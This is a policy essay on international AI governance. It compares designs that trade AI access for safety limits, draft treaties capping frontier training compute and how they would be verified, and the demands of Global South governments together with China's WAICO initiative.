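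Membership of the Collaborative could be the reward for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI, an idea that Ho and colleagues call speculative. They also warn that more useful systems, such as ones that could repair security flaws in power grids or detect misuse of other models, would probably come from highly capable general-purpose models, which are the most dangerous to distribute.

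Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave companies to national regulators. It would agree minimum standards with its members, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. One version of the standards would require national licences for frontier models above a compute threshold, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The suggested threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, but such figures go out of date quickly. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times as much compute.

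Enforcement would work through trade. Certified countries would refuse AI products whose supply chains passed through uncertified countries, and would not sell chips or models to those countries. In the stronger version, a country must adopt these trade bans to earn its own certificate. This is clever because punishment is automatic and governments would have to organise to avoid it, whereas international rules usually depend on someone making the effort to punish a violator. But if a very large market left, others might follow, and the arrangement could break down.

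The ban on exports would hardly matter to a poor country that exports no AI products, so most of the pressure to join would come from the loss of chips and models. Trager and colleagues try to make joining easier by having the organisation monitor firms on behalf of states that lack inspectors. They also want it, or a separate body, to share safe AI technology, but they describe this reward in much less detail than the penalty.

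O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" makes the exchange explicit. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and preventing countries outside the agreement from undermining these efforts. The countries that gain most from frontier AI would have to pay into programmes for other members, especially those in the Global South. Recipients could choose among subsidised models, help adapting them, dedicated computing power, capacity-building and cash. National governments would apply common standards, and experts from a central organisation, other members and intelligence services would look for violations.

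A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the United States and its democratic allies could enforce this because they account for more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain. O'Keefe also acknowledges that arms-control bodies have trouble raising money, that governments may be lenient with their own military projects, and that it is unclear whether China could or should join.

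Belfield would separate the agency that sets and checks the rules from the agreement used to enforce them. An International AI Agency would promote access and develop and monitor safeguards. Under the companion Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Belfield chose chips because they are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a country cut off from supplies soon falls behind, even if it keeps every chip it has. This partly answers O'Keefe's worry about countries that take the hardware and leave.

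The agreement would cover few products, since by Belfield's figures fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip. Belfield admits that the agreement could encourage smuggling, look like an unfair hierarchy, and antagonise China. A larger problem is that it would control frontier AI much better than less advanced AI. Belfield says the approach would lose much of its purpose if developers learned to train strong models with far less compute, or to spread training across many small sites. And a country mainly interested in running open-weight models may not need many of the newest chips, so the threat of losing them would matter less to it.

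The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) takes a different approach. It is largely the work of Chinese institutions, though one of its two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also co-wrote the proposal by Trager and colleagues. It objects to export controls and exclusive clubs, and calls for a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. The platform would set standards, review compliance, share warnings about risks, and coordinate an emergency response that could include suspending hazardous research. Conventions could gradually make its standards binding, with heavier duties for more advanced countries.

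The group proposes controlled transfers of compute, algorithms and data, special development funds, and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets in building AI capacity. Access would not depend on a country's safety record, and violations would mainly damage a state's reputation. Many governments in the Global South would accept this more readily than a chip embargo, but a developer country intent on breaking the rules could also ignore it more easily.

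None of these designs sets a fixed ceiling on frontier research, and Belfield says the proposed agency would promote frontier development and make it safer. Each design could still limit frontier research in practice, because a regulator that must approve a training run can refuse. The developer countries' restraint would then depend on how often their own regulators refused.

### The functions any version needs

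| Function | Why the exchange needs it | Proposed body | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Countries must know which rules earn access | International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues); International AI Agency (Belfield); UN platform (World Internet Conference) | Partly. International bodies publish technical standards, and some national safety institutes test models together, but no binding global standard covers frontier AI |
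| Inspection | Each side must be able to see whether the other complies | Reviews of whole jurisdictions (Trager and colleagues); data-centre audits (Belfield); expert and peer reviews (O'Keefe) | No international body has a general right to inspect AI data centres |
| Guaranteed access | The reward must survive a change of government or company policy | Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | No. Companies and their governments set the terms |
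| Finance | Many recipients can't pay for compute, training and infrastructure | Funds through the UN, World Bank and regional banks (World Internet Conference) | Scattered pledges. In November 2025 there was no dedicated long-term channel for AI |
| Dispute settlement | Somebody other than the supplier must judge whether a country has broken the rules | Mediation and arbitration open to states and companies (World Internet Conference) | Not for an AI exchange. The World Trade Organization handles trade disputes |

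Guaranteed access is the least developed of these functions, although it is the reason poorer countries would join. Trager and colleagues, O'Keefe and Belfield all explain what a recipient loses if it breaks the rules, but they say much less about a supplier that breaks its promise. "Chips for Peace" could hardly expel the United States, whose companies design most of the chips the agreement depends on.

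One possible remedy is a reserve that no single supplier controls. Ho and colleagues mention the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank as a model for the Collaborative, and an AI equivalent might hold computing capacity and licensed models for members whose supplier had cut them off without good cause. But Belfield's point about stockpiling applies here too. Unlike uranium, AI chips would be out of date within a few years, and the agency would have to go back to the same suppliers to replace them.

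## The case for limiting frontier research first, and how limits would be checked

Supporters of limiting frontier research first think the exchange designs have the order wrong. A country that receives chips, money or models five years late can still use them. But if a developer loses control of a system that can outwit the people trying to stop it, the damage would spread beyond the developer's country, and nobody could repair it.

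Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this position into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their treaty would ban building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades.

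Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most respondents therefore gave a lower figure, and all of them were guessing about something that has never happened. Scher and colleagues answer that governments already pay to prevent accidents, such as those in nuclear power, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could accept much of that reasoning, though perhaps not a halt lasting decades.

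They also argue against waiting for clearer warnings. Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training come too late, and governments would have to control every computer that could run it.

Delaying stronger AI systems would also harm people, many of them in poor countries. A stronger system might find a malaria vaccine or a cheaper way to store electricity. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up beneficial capabilities. But existing models would stay in use, and most poor countries have hardly begun to use them. A clinic without reliable electricity gains little from a better model next year. The plan would still delay discoveries that only a stronger system could make.

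### Ceilings on training, chips and research

The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and supervision for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect.

These limits are well below the amount of compute companies already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would therefore set the scale of new training back by several years, while people would keep using the older, larger models.

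A second limit, on hardware, would require anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the training limits. Under realistic but optimistic conditions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. At that rate, someone with an unmonitored cluster of this size could pass the lower training limit of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, but would have to keep the cluster secret for two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and break the main ban.

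The ceiling on retraining existing models is weaker, because the same cluster would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days.

The draft would also restrict research into better training methods. Monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, and governments would keep track of the people able to invent new ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of such people. They say they dislike banning research, but they include the ban because a limit on compute would get weaker every year without it.

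Suppose governments chose a more generous ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If C is the ceiling and t the number of years, a run at the ceiling is worth

C × 3ᵗ

in terms of the methods available at the start. After three years that is 27 times as much effective training, with no change in the law. To have the same effect as on the first day, the ceiling would have to fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three.

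The result depends heavily on the rate. If efficiency doubled each year, the gain over three years would be eightfold, and if it quadrupled, the gain would be 64-fold. The older estimate of a tenfold fall in training cost every two years works out at 3.2 times a year, but cheaper chips may account for part of that fall. The current rate could well be higher than either estimate, since AI now writes much of developers' code. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

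The chip limit would weaken in the same way. With threefold progress each year, about 5 chips could do the work of today's 16 after one year, and less than one chip could do it after three. Inspectors would have to search for single chips and eventually for home computers. If research restrictions slowed progress to 1.5 times a year, a fixed ceiling would weaken by a factor of only 3.4 in three years, and governments could keep up by adjusting it occasionally.

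### What members without frontier companies keep

The United States and China would run the agreement as the first two members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Either could veto decisions of the technical body that manages inspections. The council could admit more states, but Scher and colleagues expect candidates to be powerful countries or ones with specific leverage over AI development, and few countries in the Global South fit that description. Ordinary members would pay nothing toward the regular budget, which council members would fund, but they would have no vote on the ceilings.

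Under the halt, an ordinary member could still run existing models, train small models without permission, and buy AI chips in sales that the technical body would approve by default. The technical body could also make exceptions, even above the main ceiling, for medical technology, self-driving cars and other uses it judged safe.

Suppose a health ministry wants to train an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters to handle Tigrinya better. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Training on ten billion tokens, probably more Tigrinya text than anyone has collected, would take 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The ministry could do this without asking anyone's permission, in as little as three days on 16 H100 chips.

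If the ministry tried to build a larger model of its own, any training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from the American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the ministry would have to show the technical body all its code and training data.

The draft offers far fewer new benefits. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure as ways to encourage countries to join, but the articles on training and chips don't require anyone to supply either. The council could also limit the world's annual production of AI chips to enough to replace old ones and allow a modest expansion. Countries outside the United States and China start with about a tenth of the known supercomputing power, so this limit would make it very hard for the poorest to catch up unless somebody reserved chips for them. However, computing might become cheaper for a while, since owners who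 could no longer use their chips for giant training runs would need other customers.

Countries that stayed out would lose much more than they do now. Members would by default refuse to sell them AI chips, and could also cut off their access to cloud computing and hosted models. A poor country would therefore join largely to keep what it has, rather than to receive something new as it would in an exchange. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join willingly once they understand the danger, with economic sanctions available for those that don't.

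### Conditional limits and earlier caps

A softer treaty would let frontier research continue unless overseers found a reason to stop it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty of this kind. Developers would work under strict oversight above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits of the models and of each developer's security and management. The network could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

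For poorer countries, this has the advantage that better models keep arriving. But the safety institutes that Scholefield and colleagues list are in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, so poorer countries would depend on foreign auditors. The paper considers incentives for joining but leaves global inequality outside its scope.

The conditional treaty depends on tests that don't yet work well enough. Small changes in a test's wording can greatly change a model's score, and Britain's institute has acknowledged that testing can't certify a system as safe. The treaty's effect therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues report that one researcher, Righetti, wants tests clear enough to convince politicians that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Two others,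 Miotti and Wasil, want developers to provide evidence that their models are safe. If developers have to prove safety and no test can do that, the conditional treaty becomes a halt in practice.

In 2023, Miotti and Wasil proposed a global compute cap of 10²¹ FLOP, which member states would review at least once a year in Geneva. That year they also backed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an international institution that would replace competing national projects and be the only place allowed to develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. MAGIC's value to a country without frontier companies would depend on whether that country got a seat and a share of what MAGIC built.

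The proposed thresholds differ enormously, and so does the difficulty of enforcing them. The times below assume the same efficiency as the calculation for 16 H100s.

| Training compute | Time on 16 H100s | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 hours | Miotti and Wasil's compute cap |
| 10²² FLOP | 7 days | Approval and monitoring begin (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | Ceiling for retraining existing models (Scher and colleagues) |
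| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | General ban (Scher and colleagues); only MAGIC may go higher (Miotti and Wasil) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 years | EU category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 200 years | Reporting rule under President Biden, since revoked |

A single H100 could reach the 2023 cap in about 12 days, so enforcing it would require monitoring individual chips. Breaking a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would take thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can find, but a model may become dangerous before it reaches that cap.

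### What governments signed in 2026

Governments have so far endorsed oversight but not ceilings on frontier research. In September 2026, after a researcher at the American developer Anthropic publicly warned about the speed of AI development, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI with the arms industry. He argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that the state would step in if three heads of arms companies said they were losing control of their products.

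Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Most were European, but the presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed, as did leaders or ministers from Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. None of the 22 came from Latin America or the Caribbean. By 25 September, 26 countries had signed, still not including the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

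The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A model that crossed such a threshold would trigger a meeting, but nothing in the call would stop the training run. The signatories' only statement about benefits is that oversight shouldn't widen the gap between countries in access to them.

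The Paris Call followed on 9 November, after a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Its list of supporters was still changing as governments published it. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted one company, Sakana AI. Unlike the Canadian text, the Dutch text and the French one, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), list verification among the matters that need immediate results.

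Under the Paris Call, companies promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to maintain ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and both groups commit to sharing warnings of serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, points out that the call sets no shared risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it, although the American Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

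Sierra Leone, the only African signatory on the Dutch list, gets very little from the text. The signatories want AI to be "widely available to all" and evaluation methods to be more accessible across regions, but they commit no money, chips or training to either aim.

### How inspectors would check a ceiling

A real ceiling would need far more than disclosure. Scher and colleagues' plan starts with chips because they are physical objects made in a few factories. Within 120 days, each member would list every cluster above the limit, with its location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Members would update the register at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving AI chips, and treat broken chips as working until an inspector certified their destruction.

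Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. They would monitor the companies that make processors and high-bandwidth memory and those that package and assemble the parts. Chips made before the treaty are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can easily find sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For small clusters, the treaty would rely on each government to search its own territory under international supervision, using sales records, police powers and interviews with technicians.

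Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to work out what the chips are being used for. Training a new model may be illegal, but it uses the same hardware as running a finished one, which is legal. Large training runs usually need many chips to exchange data constantly, so inspectors could measure network traffic, power and heat, or restrict the connections between chips. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors could rerun some to see whether the results matched. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were being used for, the operator would have to switch them off.

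Chips that report on their own use would make checking the limits less intrusive. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist tampering by a capable state, and they think engineers could fit them to existing chips in another year or two. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access.

Every supervised training run would start with a report containing the code, the data and the expected compute. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour.

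Research into new methods is harder to observe than a data centre because a better algorithm can begin on a whiteboard. To detect it, the plan relies on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, who are offered protected channels and rewards. A company employee who notices a forbidden experiment may be the only person outside the project able to report it.

### Countries that host data centres or re-export chips

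Countries with no frontier companies still matter to verification if chips are kept in their territory or pass through it. A host government would have to open its data centres to inspectors and ensure they could reach each covered cluster within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. Both governments involved in a cross-border transfer would have to agree the route and custody with the technical body. A trading hub would also have to watch for dealers who split large orders into small ones.

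A dealer could sell four lots of 16 H100s, each small enough to go unregistered, to four companies with the same secret owner. Put together in one warehouse, the 64 chips would form a cluster that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. At 2025 prices the hardware would cost about $2 million, which almost any government and many criminals could afford. Scher and colleagues ask members only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor such sales, so enforcement would depend on how good the hub's customs officers and company registers were.

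Countries that host data centres or re-export chips therefore have bargaining power. The United Arab Emirates, a large chip importer, could ask for substantial concessions in return for opening its data centres to inspectors, as could Singapore for checking its re-exports. Most low-income countries have no such leverage, and they might also lose some independence. A university with 24 H100s would have to declare its machine room and admit inspectors, or move the chips to a larger facility and use them remotely. If the nearest approved facility were abroad, another government could cut off the university's access.

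### Evasion, intrusion and monopoly

The most practical objection is that a state might evade the limits by hiding a data centre or making its own chips outside the supply chain that inspectors watch. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already has the beginnings of a separate supply chain. They rely on overlapping checks, so that a state that cheated would have to deceive customs officers, electricity monitors, foreign intelligence and its own staff for a long time. This argument is reasonably convincing for very large sites, but much less so for a few hundred chips.

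The passage of time has weakened the plan more than any particular method of evasion. Scher and colleagues thought the plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that AI able to automate much of AI development would require controls on running models as well as on training them. The AI Futures Project forecast in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A secret laboratory would then need fewer human researchers, so fewer people could reveal it. Members would also have to restrict the most capable existing models, even though continued use of existing models is the main thing poorer countries were supposed to keep.

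Inspection would expose commercial secrets and private data. The draft forbids inspectors to take away storage devices or data, and requires a log of who looked at what. American and Russian inspectors carried out hundreds of visits in the first few years after the START I treaty on nuclear weapons took effect in 1994, and the IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues say such precedents show that these measures are possible, not that they would work for AI. Data centres also differ from nuclear sites because one building may hold the records of thousands of customers. A country whose hospital data was stored there would have to trust inspectors from two governments that distrust each other.

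Critics at home would also worry that a government could misuse police powers to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a private developer succeeds, between one and ten people could control the most powerful technology in history.

They give much the same answer to the charge of monopoly, the gatekeeping that Pakistan has warned about, but it is less convincing here. Today's leaders would keep the models they had already trained, while newcomers could train nothing above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Better methods would make up some of the difference, but the treaty is designed to hold those back. A halt would benefit everyone else by stopping the leaders from moving further ahead, but it would also make their existing lead very hard to close.

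Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until researchers have had years of success with alignment and governments have strong controls on misuse. World leaders might also wait for answers to unemployment and concentrated power. But the council decides by consensus, so either of its two founding members could keep the restrictions in place after the danger had passed, and the other members would have no vote on lifting them.

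## The case for putting development and an equal say first

Offering AI technology in exchange for limits on research would make poor countries earn their access to AI, and the draft treaty to halt frontier research would give most of them no vote on its ceilings. Many governments in the Global South object to starting on these terms. They argue that their people have a right to share in AI's benefits, that their states have a right to help write the rules, and that neither right depends on accepting restrictions that Washington or Beijing has drafted.

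The claim to benefits, which is about what people receive, needs a separate argument from the claim to a vote, which is about who decides. Philosophers have worked out the argument for benefits in much more detail.

### Five arguments for a right to benefit

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including AI. They define a material benefit as a good or service that a person can use, which excludes an AI tutor that a family can't subscribe to because it has no electricity. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share its technology.

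The five arguments for putting development and an equal say first begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business, and other doctors took up forceps only after a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723. A Volvo engineer invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, and the company let every carmaker copy it without paying royalties. Each argument gives a different reason for thinking that the Chamberlens did wrong and that an AI company would do wrong by acting as they did.

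One reason is that Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed the provision because they saw access to science as a precondition for economic development, so the demand is not new. But the article's second paragraph also protects authors' material interests in their scientific work, which a company could cite against sharing its technology.

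Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base their argument on a few rights, such as those to food, health and education. They argue that if a technology is necessary to secure one of these rights, or is the best feasible way to do so, people who lack the technology have a claim on those able to provide it. They admit that AI isn't yet necessary for most of these purposes, that the duty may fall on states before companies, and that the claim ends once people's basic needs are met. A right to health might therefore support a claim to software that detects tuberculosis on X-rays, but it would do little to support a firm's claim to an agent that writes its advertising.

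The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such cap. If someone can do extraordinary good with little sacrifice, they ought to. A company that has already trained a model can let another clinic use it for a tiny fraction of what the training cost. Critics can reply that somebody had to pay enormous sums for the training. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small relative to the possible gains, though they acknowledge that some moral theories also count the absolute cost.

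Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base their third argument on luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a high-income country, and neither child chose where to be born. Many people would call that unfair, but fewer agree that unfairness alone gives people who did nothing to cause it a duty to help. It is also unclear why the remedy should be technology rather than money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology has an unusually large effect on people's opportunities, and that rich countries are not transferring the money anyway. Recipient governments might still prefer money if offered the choice.

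Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument about the "global tree of knowledge" fits AI most closely. Developers rely on centuries of mathematics, publicly funded research and a vast amount of text that other people wrote. They collect this knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it, so fairness requires them to give something back. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that nobody owes payment for a benefit that simply falls on them, but this doesn't excuse developers, who actively gather what they use. The argument is harder to extend to everyone, because a young child or a farmer on a remote island may have contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that nobody can trace individual contributions, and that sharing with everyone is the best practical way to repay those who did contribute. This is sensible as policy, but it doesn't quite prove that everyone has a right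 to a share.

Finally, poor countries live under rules of trade, finance and property that they can't realistically leave. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider these rules unjust even by modest standards. They point to trade rules that protect industries in rich countries, and to rules that let whoever controls a government sell the country's natural resources. People who gain from an unjust system, or have the power to repair it, should help repair it. This argument depends on why countries are poor, which economists dispute, whereas the argument from luck depends only on the fact that they are poor.

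The case is fairly robust, because someone who rejects one or two of these arguments may still accept the others. Its conclusion is also quite modest. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject the idea that developers may keep all the benefits, but they allow developers a larger share than everyone else. In their view, free services, subsidised models, cash from a trust financed by AI profits, and even ordinary sales could all satisfy the claim to a share of the benefits, provided that prices don't keep people out. Where a technology could also do great harm, they accept that developers may need to withhold the knowledge and provide useful services instead. A government that wants model weights or advanced chips would need further arguments.

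These claims belong to people, so a patient does not forfeit her share in medical AI when her government refuses to admit inspectors, yet an exchange would withhold it from her. Because the claims belong to people, they also limit what her government can demand. If it receives an AI system and gives it to the secret police, it has satisfied nobody's right to benefit, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think states should restrict uses of AI that threaten human rights.

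### Why every state should have a say

The right that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend doesn't include a say in how AI is governed. They think a right to a say probably exists, but they set it aside. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the best short argument for that right at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. She said AI will affect every state, so every state must have the opportunity to shape the rules.

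This familiar democratic principle is particularly strong when one country's decisions put others at risk. If an American or Chinese developer lost control of a model, the damage could reach Barbados, which had no part in the decision to train it. The principle doesn't settle how much say each state should have. An "opportunity to shape" rules could mean an equal vote, a veto or merely a chance to comment. One vote per country would give Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, the same weight as India, with 1.4 billion.

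### What governments asked for in September 2026

Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations raised AI at the UN in 2026, up from five in 2022 (Reuters, in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches which show that governments in the Global South want different things, some of which are hard to combine.

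Pakistan was the most open to slowing down. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan takes seriously the calls to pace frontier AI. "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping," he added, meaning that a few countries or companies shouldn't use the slowdown to control everyone else's access. Pakistan could presumably accept limits on frontier research if existing technology were still shared.

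Nigeria objected to the emphasis on danger. Vice-President Kashim Shettima, who delivered President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Shettima accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but put more weight on how the technology could help health care, schools, farming and the economy.

India's main concern was each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, also said that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South, so India sees itself partly as a supplier. This position conflicts most directly with a research ceiling. For instance, the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would rule out a large Indian model.

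Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access, which an exchange could in principle provide. Barbados made a procedural demand, for rules that every state can shape, which no amount of free technology would satisfy.

In November, Mottley demanded an emergency cut-off that the buyer controls. This was more practical, because a buyer could act without waiting for a global agreement or for the seller's help. But if Barbados switched off its copy of a model, those in other countries would keep running, so a cut-off would work much better against local malfunctions than against a model that is spreading or attacking computers from abroad.

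Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, backed a proposed UN fund for capacity-building, and her foreign minister said that developing countries must be more than users of technology from elsewhere. South Africa's foreign minister wanted Africa to help set the rules. Both governments linked AI to their minerals. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed any regulation of AI in advance.

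Before the Global Dialogue, governments had likewise ranked capacity-building above safety, which most other groups put first. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, count more than 130 countries in the Global South. So if the governments that responded roughly mirrored the UN's membership, the ranking mostly reflects what poorer states want.

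The disagreement with the safety-first groups may be smaller than it appears from the ranking. Capacity-building can mean teaching officials to test a model, investigate an incident or defend a hospital's computers, and a country without such officials can't enforce safety rules even if it agrees with them. The two priorities diverge when money is short, or when the danger lies in a foreign laboratory that local officials can't enter.

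An equal say also does little for developing countries if the most powerful country doesn't want common rules. They could win every vote in the General Assembly and still have no influence over an American training run. Dunya News reported that President Donald Trump dismissed concerns about AI risks as a "hoax".

### The organisation founded in Shanghai

China has offered these countries an institution of their own. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

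The founders include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa. Eight more countries, among them Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, cites a Chinese estimate in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's land and people, though China alone has about 1.4 billion of those people.

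Of the five governments that made clearly different demands in September, only Pakistan's is on SESEC's list. India, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Barbados are missing, so WAICO can't claim to speak for the Global South as a whole.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has gone through the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is supposed to widen access to AI, support capacity-building, align national strategies and technical standards, encourage open-source development, and run a platform that matches members' needs with what others can supply. A health ministry looking for a diagnostic tool could use the platform to find a developer. None of these functions involves inspecting laboratories or limiting training runs.

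A Council of all the members will make decisions, and a Secretariat will carry them out. Any state may apply without first meeting safety standards, and members may leave with a year's notice. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision. With the 29 founders as members, 20 would make a quorum, and if all 20 voted, 14 could pass a decision. (Magliveras says 13, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3.) With all 37 signatories as members, the numbers would be 25 and 17.

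These rules give China no veto, which is a real concession to the demand for an equal say. On paper, a member such as Lesotho has more power in WAICO than it would have under the draft treaty to halt frontier research. But members' equal vote covers only how to cooperate over AI. The Council has no authority over how far frontier research should go or, most importantly, over what Chinese companies may train.

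The organisation may also start very small, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. SESEC describes all 37 signatories as members, which is premature until each has ratified. With three members, two could form a quorum and take decisions for the whole organisation. Magliveras thinks the organisation's future would be in doubt if membership didn't then grow substantially.

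The agreement lists the sources of funding but leaves the amounts to the Council. Members will pay annual contributions based on the scale used by the UN's Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes and another for the least developed countries. WAICO may also earn revenue from projects and, with the Council's approval, accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, provided it doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. But if China pays for most of the programmes, it will have a lot of influence over which ones go ahead, whatever the voting rules.

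The most specific offers so far have come from China itself. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists President Xi Jinping's promises for the next five years:

- 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries
- centres for applying AI, set up with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states
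- "Mazu", an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather, in 30 countries.

Spread evenly over 130 countries, the training places come to about 38 per country, or fewer than eight a year. Those trainees could staff a small ministry office, but they would be too few to build a national AI industry, and some would probably leave for better-paid jobs abroad. The weather system is easier to judge, because people in the 30 countries will be able to see whether the warnings arrive in time.

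### An answer to the South, or dependence on China?

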